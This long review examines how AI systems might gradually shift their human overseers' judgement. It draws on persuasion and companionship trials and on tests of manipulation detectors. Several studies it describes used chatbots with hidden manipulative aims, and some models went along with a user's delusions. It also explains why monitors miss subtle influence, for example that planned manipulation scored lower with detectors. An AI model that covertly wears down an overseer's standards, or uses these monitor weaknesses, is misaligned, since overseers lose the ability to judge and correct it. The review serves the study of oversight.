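Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples are tiny and they chose the ratings themselves, so the examples prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually does. The paper also assumes that the designer knows every possible standard and exactly how the system's actions affect it. If anything, this strengthens the conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with all that information. Carroll and colleagues note, however, that people manage to help one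 another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Limiting influence without forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and argue that a system in regular use cannot avoid influencing people. They propose that it improve the person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the size of the influence at each step and sets a budget for the total, measured against a reference policy. The budget would matter most for cumulative influence. For example, a cap of one point a week would allow a one-point shift every week for eight weeks, while a budget of five points would stop it in the sixth.

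They also model a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and the AI's actions separately from the interface that designers build around it. In the code-review example, that would separate the engineer's wrong estimate from any lowering of her standard. Another of their limits is that the person, looking back with their final preferences, should not regret how things went. This seems weaker, because Bob would pass the test once he believed the theories. The proposal is a sketch, and it leaves open how to measure most of these quantities in a real overseer.

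*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which judgement an AI system should follow when people revise the moral judgements it was trained on. It argues that a later judgement deserves more weight if the person has thought the matter through, and less if they have stopped considering all the information in front of them. An overseer's approval rate is therefore not enough to determine how much weight her later judgements deserve, because it could rise by the same amount in either case.

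### Why drift has no neutral baseline

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. This covers both accidental and planned effects, whether good or bad. The definition is hard to apply to an overseer, who would have nothing to oversee if the system did nothing. Social media researchers have a similar problem. They have compared platforms' algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and still disagree about which comparison is right.

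Even a perfect measurement of influence would not settle whether the influence was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Most people would object to converting Bob and be more comfortable with nudging Diana. Any rule based only on the numbers, however, must treat the two cases alike.

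The strict overseer's standards could also change for a good reason. Suppose the system spends its one step explaining a new set of tests, and the overseer then recognises sound work that she had been rejecting because it was unfamiliar. Her approval rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and every figure in the first table stays the same. The initial-reward objective would rule out the explanation, since it gives up one output and gains nothing by her old standard. An overseer might well want such an explanation, but the model cannot directly express a wish to be taught, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer who has rightly learned to rely on a dependable system has also drifted in the same direction as one who has been worn down.

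A monitor for drift therefore has to measure it from a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose the overseer approves 90 of 100 outputs in week eight but would have approved only 60 of them by her week-one standard. A colleague who has never worked with the system approves 70, because the company has dropped a documentation rule since week one. If the overseer reviewed all 100 slowly, with the repair log beside her, she would approve 80. Her drift is then 30 points from her week-one standard, 20 from her colleague's judgment or 10 from her own slow review, and each figure is correct for its baseline.

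The initial standard has the advantage that the system had no chance to influence it, and an organisation can easily record it by keeping the overseer's early decisions. The recommender study by Carroll and colleagues includes a measure of this type, which compares the value of a user's chosen items under the user's shifted tastes with their value under the original ones. The gap would be 2.7 approvals (8.1 minus 5.4) for the softened overseer, but it would be the same for the overseer who had the tests explained to her. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, because people's preferences change for many ordinary reasons.

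Updating the baseline regularly doesn't fix this, because each new baseline includes the drift so far. If an overseer's approval rate for similar work climbs by three percentage points a month, it goes from 60 to 90 per cent in ten months, but a check that resets every month never measures a change of more than three points. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a system on fresh ratings, since someone whose preferences the system has already locked in may express them again.

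The standard on reflection is the most attractive in principle, since under it the explanation would count as an improvement and the softening as a loss. Philosophers have long used similar standards, such as Richard Brandt's ideal observer, who is "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". No actual overseer is like that, and in practice someone has to ask a person the system may already have changed. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgement. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have altered that judgement, and suggests requiring the person to agree both before and after. This protects much better against manipulation, but it lets overseers veto changes while they are still inexperienced. For example, the engineer in week one might refuse to relax a check that has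 since become pointless.

Comparing the overseer with an unexposed peer avoids some of these problems. The peer's standard keeps up with new rules and changes in the work, and the system has not influenced it, which makes comparison groups a natural practical baseline. This baseline comes close to the recommender study's other baseline, "natural shifts", which are the changes in a user's tastes that would have occurred under random recommendations. But the peer hasn't seen the system's record. If the failure rate has fallen, the exposed overseer may know this while the peer doesn't, and her justified trust will look like drift. The peer may also have been stricter or more lenient from the start. And in a company where every engineer reviews AI-written code, an unexposed peer may be hard to find.

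## Experiments with repeated exposure to AI

The formal models show how small influences on an overseer could add up, but testing whether they do requires experiments on people. Most experiments on AI persuasion end after one conversation. A few have followed people for weeks, and their results vary a good deal with what the researchers measured.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test is a field experiment whose analysis plan was registered in advance. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, then had a single conversation openly aimed at persuading them.

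Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

A shift of 0.034 is probably too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and an unadjusted comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow that somewhat. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as 0.12, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

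The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, which came at the end, when its effect was fresh, while the early covert arguments had weeks to fade. But fading can't explain most of the gap. If the open conversation kept 36 to 42 per cent of its effect for a month, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the remaining shift would still be 0.13 to 0.15, about four times the covert figure.

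The harder problem is the dose. The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never brought up the policy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it, and a small average can come from a failure at either step. Let $p$ be the share of participants who discussed the policy with the chatbot, and $e$ the average shift among them. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, then

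$$p \times e = 0.034.$$

Very different pairs of numbers fit this.

| Share who discussed the policy | Average shift among them | Share of the open conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 | 9% |

The experiment's headline result could mean that covert argument works nearly as well as open argument but reached only 10 per cent of participants, or that it reached all of them and had almost no effect. Surveys narrow this range only a little. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton, cites estimates that between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey question is worded. One economic policy would presumably come up less often in eight weeks than elections have in all of someone's use of AI. Low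 exposure therefore probably explains a good part of the result, though how much is not yet known.

Kalla's conclusion also depends on exposure. Chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the risk to democracies. That is reasonable for voters. Eight days earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world. The field experiment supports that view, at least for persuasion that people haven't asked for.

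Unlike a voter, an overseer has the job of reading what the system sends her. Its messages are mostly about its own work, so the topic comes up every time. In the terms of the table, $p$ is 100 per cent for her, but the experiment does not show what $e$ would be.

Eight weeks may also be too short to tell whether the shifts fade steadily or are partly permanent. After a year of equal weekly pushes, the covert shift would be about 0.04 standard deviations if the effects faded steadily. If 40 per cent of each push were permanent, it would be about 0.19, more than half the shift from the open conversation.

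The chatbot also had the harder task of arguing against what people already believed. A system that has learned to please its overseer would more often tell her that she was right or that the work was going well, so she would have less reason to resist.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

A trial of AI companionship controlled the dose much better, although the researchers varied the system's warmth rather than having it argue for anything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have lived through things and took a personal interest in the user.

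The 2,028 participants in the main trial were representative of UK adults. Each was randomly assigned one version and talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. A further 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later. Nearly nine in ten people finished each study.

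After each session, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

A developer who compared the versions only on the first day would have overstated the advantage of warmth nearly threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on ratings from single interactions, which is when warmth appeals most. An approval-directed system that aimed for first-day approval would make the same mistake. The later ratings seem the better guide here because the people giving them knew the model better, which is a reason not to treat an overseer's earliest judgements as the correct baseline by default.

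Other measures followed quite different courses over the month.

| Measure | Difference between warm and cold versions | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 11 points in the first session | Fell to 4 points |
| Helpfulness | Close to zero | No reliable change |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14 points on average | Present after a week, then stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10 points on average | Shrank |
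| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points on average | Grew |

People drifted at different rates on different measures, so a check that compared them in week one and week four would catch only some of the changes. It would show a fall in engagingness and a rise in sadness, but it would miss the change in how people saw the AI, which had already happened by the first weekly survey.

Ratings of helpfulness are the closest thing in the trial to an overseer's judgement of quality. Average ratings of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.22 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.85 to 2.29. Four weeks of warmth did not lead people to think the model more useful, which is fairly reassuring. But the ratings may have been equally wrong throughout, because someone who asks for advice on a family quarrel can't look up the right answer afterwards.

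### Growing reliance and a falling opinion

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it gave them. The warm versions raised reliance by 2.7 points, but the topic mattered more. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

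Over the same month, participants' helpfulness ratings for the emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for the political ones, even though participants came to rely more on the emotional conversations. If something similar happened to an overseer, asking her what she thought of the system's work would not reveal how much she had come to depend on it.

Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions and slightly faster for the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise may therefore be partly a reaction to the approaching end, and it might have been smaller in a trial with no end date.

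Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI after the last session. The odds that they did were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. This result is useful because it measures behavior, while most of the others rely on self-reports, but saying goodbye to a chatbot is very different from approving its code.

### Whether the conversations built on one another

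Comparing the two studies gives the strongest sign of accumulation. After a month of daily conversations, people who had the warm versions scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI systems are really conscious. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points. Interest in seeking AI companionship rose by 5.8 points with daily exposure and 1.3 points with one exposure. Neither single-exposure effect was distinguishable from zero.

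Kirk and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool but did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with. The timing of the final survey also makes them hard to compare, because the daily group answered it soon after their last conversation and the others answered it a month after theirs. Suppose one warm conversation raises interest in AI companionship by 3 points, and 40 per cent of that increase remains after a month. The final survey would then show an increase of about 1.2 points, close to the actual figure. The daily group's higher score could come from twenty conversations that built on one another, or largely from the last few.

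The distinction may matter less for oversight than it seems, because an overseer who works with a system every day never has a month away from it in which to forget. It would matter for choosing a remedy, though. A week away from the system might restore much of her earlier judgement if the influence comes mostly from the last few conversations, but not if it accumulates across conversations.

Some effects clearly did not build up, and one weakened with repetition. After twenty sessions, people's emotional health differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions. This null result is easier to interpret than the one in Kalla's experiment because the schedule gave everyone regular exposure. Warmth also improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this improvement shrank over the month and did not lead to better wellbeing.

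### Memory, warmth and averages

Giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it, or to their wellbeing. They did notice the difference, scoring the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Memory also made them slightly more inclined to see the AI as a friend (by 3.0 points) and to say that AI seems conscious (by 4.5 points). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* likewise found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point to their persuasive effect on average.

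A system can change its overseer over time without remembering her. The effects on reliance and attachment depended little on the model's memory, and wiping the system's history every evening would not undo any changes in the person.

A system's memory of a user can still alter its answers. In the CITP audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five US states asked their own accounts the same election questions with memory on and off, in the last days before the 2026 midterms. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The difference was mainly in what the answers emphasised, and the audit found no substantial change in their tone or sources. The analysis is preliminary and did not test whether anyone's opinion moved. A monitor would need about 1,600 independent scores to detect a slant of this size reliably, and few people would exchange that many messages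 about an election.

In the companionship trial, the moderately warm version had the greatest effect on engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship. People found the warmest version less appealing and partly resisted it. A monitor that scored each message for warmth and flagged the highest scores would therefore catch the warmest version but miss the one that affected users most. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little more than halfway from neutral to the moderately warm version.

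Participants varied widely around these averages. The researchers grouped them by whether their liking for the model and their separation distress rose or fell. Both rose for 45 per cent of participants and fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the model more without feeling more separation distress. The remaining 23 per cent liked the model less but felt more separation distress, the pattern the researchers associate with dependency. Warm versions of the model produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

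### What heavier use does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by MIT and OpenAI, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. That is about 11 messages per person per day, close to the ten per working day assumed in the earlier monitoring calculations. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

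At first the voice versions seemed to protect people against loneliness and dependence better than text did. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. As with engagingness in the companionship trial, studying only light use would have given too favourable a picture.

Heavier daily users were also lonelier and more dependent on the AI, and they socialised less. This held for every voice and every type of conversation, but it is weak evidence that heavy use causes these problems, because participants chose how much to talk and lonely people may have talked more. The researchers mainly set out to test the effects of voice and of personal topics, which they assigned at random. These effects are the subject of the two preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial.

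The results on conversation topic are more relevant to work. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. This is a little worrying because an overseer is a heavy user whose conversations are nearly all non-personal, although the finding again depends on how much people chose to use the chatbot.

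It also seems to conflict with the companionship trial, in which personal topics increased reliance, but the two findings may be compatible. Kirk and colleagues compared personal topics with policy debates and asked about acting on the AI's advice, while Fang compared them with open-ended conversation and reported emotional dependence. A person can follow a system's advice without feeling attached to it, and for an overseer, following the advice is the more important risk.

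### How much of a shift lasts

Most of the evidence on retention comes from single conversations about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports an experiment in which UK adults talked with GPT-4o about a political issue. The persuasive conversations lasted 9 minutes on average. The researchers surveyed participants again after a month and compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation. They found that 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained, which is a large share for such a brief exposure.

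David Rand, a senior author of that study and of related election experiments, gives somewhat different figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He says that around half of the effect in Britain and a third in the United States remained after a month, and that any evidence of effects lasting that long is comparatively rare in social science. The immediate shift in the US experiment was almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, so a third of it would be a little over 1 point.

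If between a third and a half of the effect remains at follow-up and the fading is steady, the combined effect of weekly conversations would level off at four to six times the effect of one. But a single follow-up can't confirm that the fading is steady or show what a second conversation would have added.

No experiment described here shows whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up. Kalla repeated persuasion in one direction on one topic but could not control how often people received it. Kirk and colleagues controlled the schedule but did not try to move people towards a particular opinion. To find out, researchers would have to give one group a single persuasive conversation and another group a fixed number of them, then test both groups at the same interval after their last conversation.

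The experiments on single conversations help explain which kinds of message are likely to persuade an overseer. Across the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, messages with more factual claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 percentage points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reached a similar explanation in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* by comparing AI with human experts. AI systems beat world championship debaters at persuasion, but after coaching, human experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

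An AI agent's progress reports contain many factual claims, and the agent can make these claims much faster than anyone can check them. But an overseer often reads reports without discussing them. In the earlier study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so reading alone probably persuades people less. An engineer who questions the agent about each change gets better information, but she also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade her.

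### From paid volunteers to professional overseers

The participants in the companionship trial spent between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes with the model over the month. The engineer in the code-review example would pass the upper figure halfway through her first week of full reviews, and eight weeks of them would take about 53 hours, far longer than any exposure these researchers controlled.

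Drift may not increase in proportion to hours of exposure. In that trial, people's view of the AI as a friend or a tool settled within a week, after less than an hour of conversation. If an overseer's trust settles after a similar amount of exposure, it could do so on her first day, before anyone has recorded a baseline. But reliance during emotional conversations was still increasing in the fourth week, and a four-week trial cannot show where it would have stopped.

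Feedback is the difference most likely to protect a professional. People who have changed their minds about an economic policy seldom get clear proof that they were wrong, whereas the engineer has a repair log, and some faulty changes will eventually cause problems that customers notice. This feedback should limit errors in her beliefs if she hears about the failures and can connect them to changes she approved. It will help little if another team makes the repairs or the fault appears months later. In the example, she received news of every failure but took in only half of it.

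Expertise should help too, but more with some questions than others. A payments engineer can judge a claim about retry logic far better than a member of the public can judge a claim about tax. But she can't know from her training how often this particular agent fails, so she depends on its record and its reports for that, much as anyone else would. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not show how well experts resist persuasion in their own field, because they recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers to persuade other people.

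Overseers also have more at stake than the participants, who faced little consequence for rating a chatbot too kindly. An overseer who approves a serious fault may be held responsible for it, and fear of that should make her more careful at first, though perhaps not after a long run of successes. She also has deadlines, and careful review takes time that the volunteers did not have to find.

These trials measured attitudes to a policy, feelings about an AI companion and general wellbeing. Their largest gap is that participants did not judge, at both the start and the end, whether the same piece of work was good enough to approve, so the trials offer some evidence about beliefs and reliance but almost none about standards. Helpfulness ratings come closest, but they reflect a participant's whole impression of a conversation and don't show whether an overseer would still reject a code change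 that lacks a test.

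## Tests of whether monitors can predict changes in belief

The trials of repeated exposure relied on participants' own answers to measure how they had changed, but a monitor usually has only the text of their conversations with the AI. Several recent studies recorded both the text and the change in the person, so they show how well a reader could guess the change from the text.

A monitor might try to detect tactics, such as flattery or false urgency, or to predict how much a reader's beliefs will change. These are different tasks, though they are easy to confuse because people use tactics to change beliefs. A reader may be unmoved by a clumsy appeal to fear but change her mind after reading ten accurate facts in a row. In the code-review example, the engineer's beliefs change even though there is no tactic to detect.

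### Manipulation scores and belief shift

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In the study, 1,035 adults in the US and UK each chose an everyday question to ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. They first rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For investing, the statement was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. They then talked to GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges and rated the statement again. The difference between the two ratings is the belief shift.

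The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as steering people towards risky investments, and two had a beneficial aim. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average in one direction or the other. Those whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief.

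Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using several existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. They compared the nine resulting scores with the size of each belief shift. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from no relation. The ninth, for a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, was 0.137.

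This does not show that the detectors are bad at finding manipulation, because a chatbot with no hidden aim can also change people's beliefs by telling them something new, and a manipulative one can fail to change them. The comparison also ignored the direction of the change, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's advice counted the same as one who accepted it. Part of the problem may be that tactics are hard to label. Two trained annotators who labelled the tactics in 98 of the chatbot's turns chose the same label only 55 per cent of the time.

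### Asking a model to predict the shift

Shen and colleagues also gave four language models each transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. This time the comparison counted the direction of the change in rating as well as its size.

| Who predicts | Correlation with the actual shift | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
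| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Someone who always predicts no change | – | 15.7 |

The correlation shows whether the people a model predicted would move most did move most. It ignores scale, so a model that predicted exactly double every shift would have a perfect correlation and large errors. The average error shows how many points the predictions were off by. The last row gives the error from predicting that nobody would change, which equals the average size of the shifts. Only GPT-4o clearly beat it. The models could rank people moderately well, but most predicted the number of points no better than this baseline, which doesn't use the conversation.

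The models' predictions were also consistently biased. Llama's were 2.8 points too high on average, and GPT-4o's were 1.3 points too low. Biases this small hardly matter for one conversation, but a monitor that added up its predictions would add up its bias too. After 40 conversations, Llama's bias would total 112 points on a 100-point scale. A developer could subtract a known bias, but only if it stayed the same for new people and new topics.

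The correlations may overstate how well the models can predict shifts from the text alone. Someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise, so the first rating, which the models had, predicts some of the shift by itself. But people asked the same thing twice rarely give the same number, and this noise lowers the correlations. If half of the variation in measured shifts were noise, a correlation of 0.4 with the measured shift would correspond to about 0.57 with the true shift.

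Personal information about the participant did not reliably improve the predictions, and the chatbot's behavior mattered more. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.54 when the chatbot used a personal profile for a harmful aim. When the chatbot used a profile for a beneficial aim, the four models' correlations ranged from only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effects of overt persuasion are easier to predict. If so, these predictions would be weakest for subtle influence, where they would be most useful to a per-output monitor.

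### What a correlation of 0.4 means for flagging

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations and flags the 100 with the largest predicted shifts in belief. If the predicted and real shifts both follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.4, about 27 of the flagged conversations will be among the 100 that moved people most. The monitor would find 15 of them if the correlation were 0.137, and 10 if it flagged at random. To catch 80 of the 100 with a correlation of 0.4, it would have to flag about 530 conversations.

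With 27 in 100 flags correct, the monitor is accurate enough for choosing whom to interview briefly, but too many flags are wrong to justify blocking messages or suspending a system.

A deployed monitor would also lack the overseer's rating of her belief from before each conversation. Someone would have to ask her for it, and they could then ask again afterwards, which would make the prediction unnecessary.

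### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, measured tactics and effects separately. It reports nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read a set of one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version also had instructions to use manipulative cues, while the other had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. Participants rated their beliefs before and after, then had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

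An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses from the version with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent from the other. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but what people believed or did afterwards did not differ significantly between the two versions.

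A monitor that counts cues would need only about 50 responses to tell the two versions apart with a 95 per cent catch rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, assuming the responses were independent. It would then flag one version and pass the other, although both changed people's minds to a similar degree.

On the other topics, the instruction to manipulate affected some measures. With it, more people strengthened their existing views about investments, and more people reversed their preferences about supplements. The researchers did not count cues on those topics, because they had checked the judge only on policy.

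Results for individual cues were also mixed. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

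The AI judge's errors in counting cues may also have made any real link between cues and beliefs look weaker. The judge was correct on 95 per cent of the clear cases that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human annotators on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to be difficult.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that the frequency of attempted manipulation matters even when the attempts fail, because trying to bypass someone's reasoning is itself a wrong. That is a good reason to detect manipulative tactics, but a low count of them doesn't show that nobody's beliefs changed. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A monitor calibrated on one group could therefore easily misjudge another, such as professional overseers. In DeepMind's own summary of the study,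 *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### Few false alarms and many misses

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested a detector on conversations in which language models played both the assistant and the user. This let them produce thousands of conversations and know which assistants were malicious. The simulated users faced eight decisions, from what to have for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. Each decision had 815 conversations with a helpful assistant and 184 with one instructed to lead users away from their own goals. The detector was another language model, which summarised what each speaker was trying to achieve and then judged whether the conversation was manipulative.

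When the detector had to answer yes or no, it missed 73 per cent of the malicious assistants. It wrongly flagged 15 of 6,520 helpful conversations, although the paper's abstract reports zero false positives. Pi and colleagues then had the detector score each conversation from 0 to 10 and set a low threshold of 2. Misses fell to 20 per cent, and false alarms rose to 129, or 2 per cent. Nearly half of the false alarms came from the question about reporting wrongdoing, where a helpful assistant has good reason to mention risks. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best on these same conversations, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

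Nearly a fifth of the assistants in this test were malicious, which makes the detector look better than it would in real use. In 100,000 real conversations, perhaps 100 would be manipulative. At the same error rates, the scoring version would catch 80 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. The yes-or-no version would catch 27 and raise about 230.

Simulated users were also easier to sway when the conversation ran one exchange longer. The extra exchange raised the share of users who accepted the malicious assistant's advice from 15 to 36 per cent when the assistant had planned its approach, and from 2 to 6 per cent when it had not. Planning made the assistant at least six times as successful, yet it lowered the detector's manipulation scores.

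These acceptance rates are weak evidence of how people would respond, because they measure what a language model writes when asked to play a person with certain hobbies and traits. A simulated user has no job to lose, doesn't get tired after the tenth review of the day, and has no memory of a good month with the same assistant. Models trained to be agreeable may give in sooner than a person would, or they may recognise a familiar trick that a person would miss. Replacing people with simulations also seems to affect the AI being tested. In the DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation. Simulations are a cheap way to compare detectors on the same text, but they can't show how many people would change their minds or how long the change would last.

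### Thirty days of the same script

The AI's own behaviour can also change over a long conversation, and a test of single messages will miss that. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 language models in late 2025. The messages came from an invented user, stressed and isolated, who begins by asking about online privacy and gradually develops delusions about technology, including the AI itself. Four trained raters judged how far each reply recognised that the user might be ill. The researchers describe four harmful patterns:

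- Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the problem on day 3 and at once advised the user to stop talking to it and see a professional. The researchers consider this premature, because it left no time to reassure the user or help him test his beliefs.
- Two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem in the first two weeks and settled on that view later. They went on offering their own support and never advised the user to step back from the chatbot.
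- Six models, including GPT-4o, recognised it only after three weeks, and most of them wavered.
- Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never recognised it and became more involved in the delusions.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the problem within a week and fit none of these patterns.

No model recognised the problem on the first two days, so a test that used only the opening message would have rated all 15 alike. A test on a later day would have depended heavily on which day it was. Claude Opus 4.1 changed its approach almost overnight on day 21, and Claude Opus 3 went back and forth without settling. Even a daily score could mislead. The four models that never recognised the problem got the same low rating throughout, but over the month they gave fewer factual explanations and more emotional support. (The raters agreed poorly about emotional support,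 so that part is less certain.)

Each model had only one such conversation, and another run might have gone differently. The script also didn't change in response to the replies, so the study can't show how they would have affected a real person's beliefs. Still, an overseer's AI may also accumulate months of context, and a system that passed its tests in week one may respond differently in week eight.

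### What the text does reveal

However, there is decent evidence that text carries information about its effects. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models influence people in dialogue, used human debates in which some replies were labeled as having changed someone's view. An AI judge's scores separated those replies from the rest well. This result is more encouraging than those in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, perhaps because people in a debate argue openly, whereas the chatbots in that study concealed their goals.

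A person's replies give some evidence of whether she is being persuaded. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. In the examples they examined by hand, people who ended up persuaded tended to agree more during the conversation, while those who did not asked more questions and were more sceptical. A monitor could look for the same signs in an overseer who discusses the work with her AI, but it would have little evidence to use if she only clicks "approve".

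Flagging manipulative tactics can also protect people, even if the number of tactics doesn't predict how far their beliefs will move. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that marked manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages, explained them and named the hidden aim they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim.

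This is compatible with the near-zero correlations if the flags work mainly as a warning about the chatbot itself. A user who learns that a chatbot may be working against her can discount all of its advice, whichever tactic was flagged. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same flags would make people distrust an honest one.

In 12 preliminary interviews, Smith and colleagues also found that people read the short tags on individual messages but rarely used a panel that listed every tactic found so far, because it held too much information. Anyone who builds a longer record of an AI's influence will have the same problem getting an overseer to read it.

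*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar tool, in which a separate classifier checks each turn and warns the user about manipulative patterns. Its exploratory results suggest that people who recognise manipulation do not necessarily resist it, so warnings may not always be enough.

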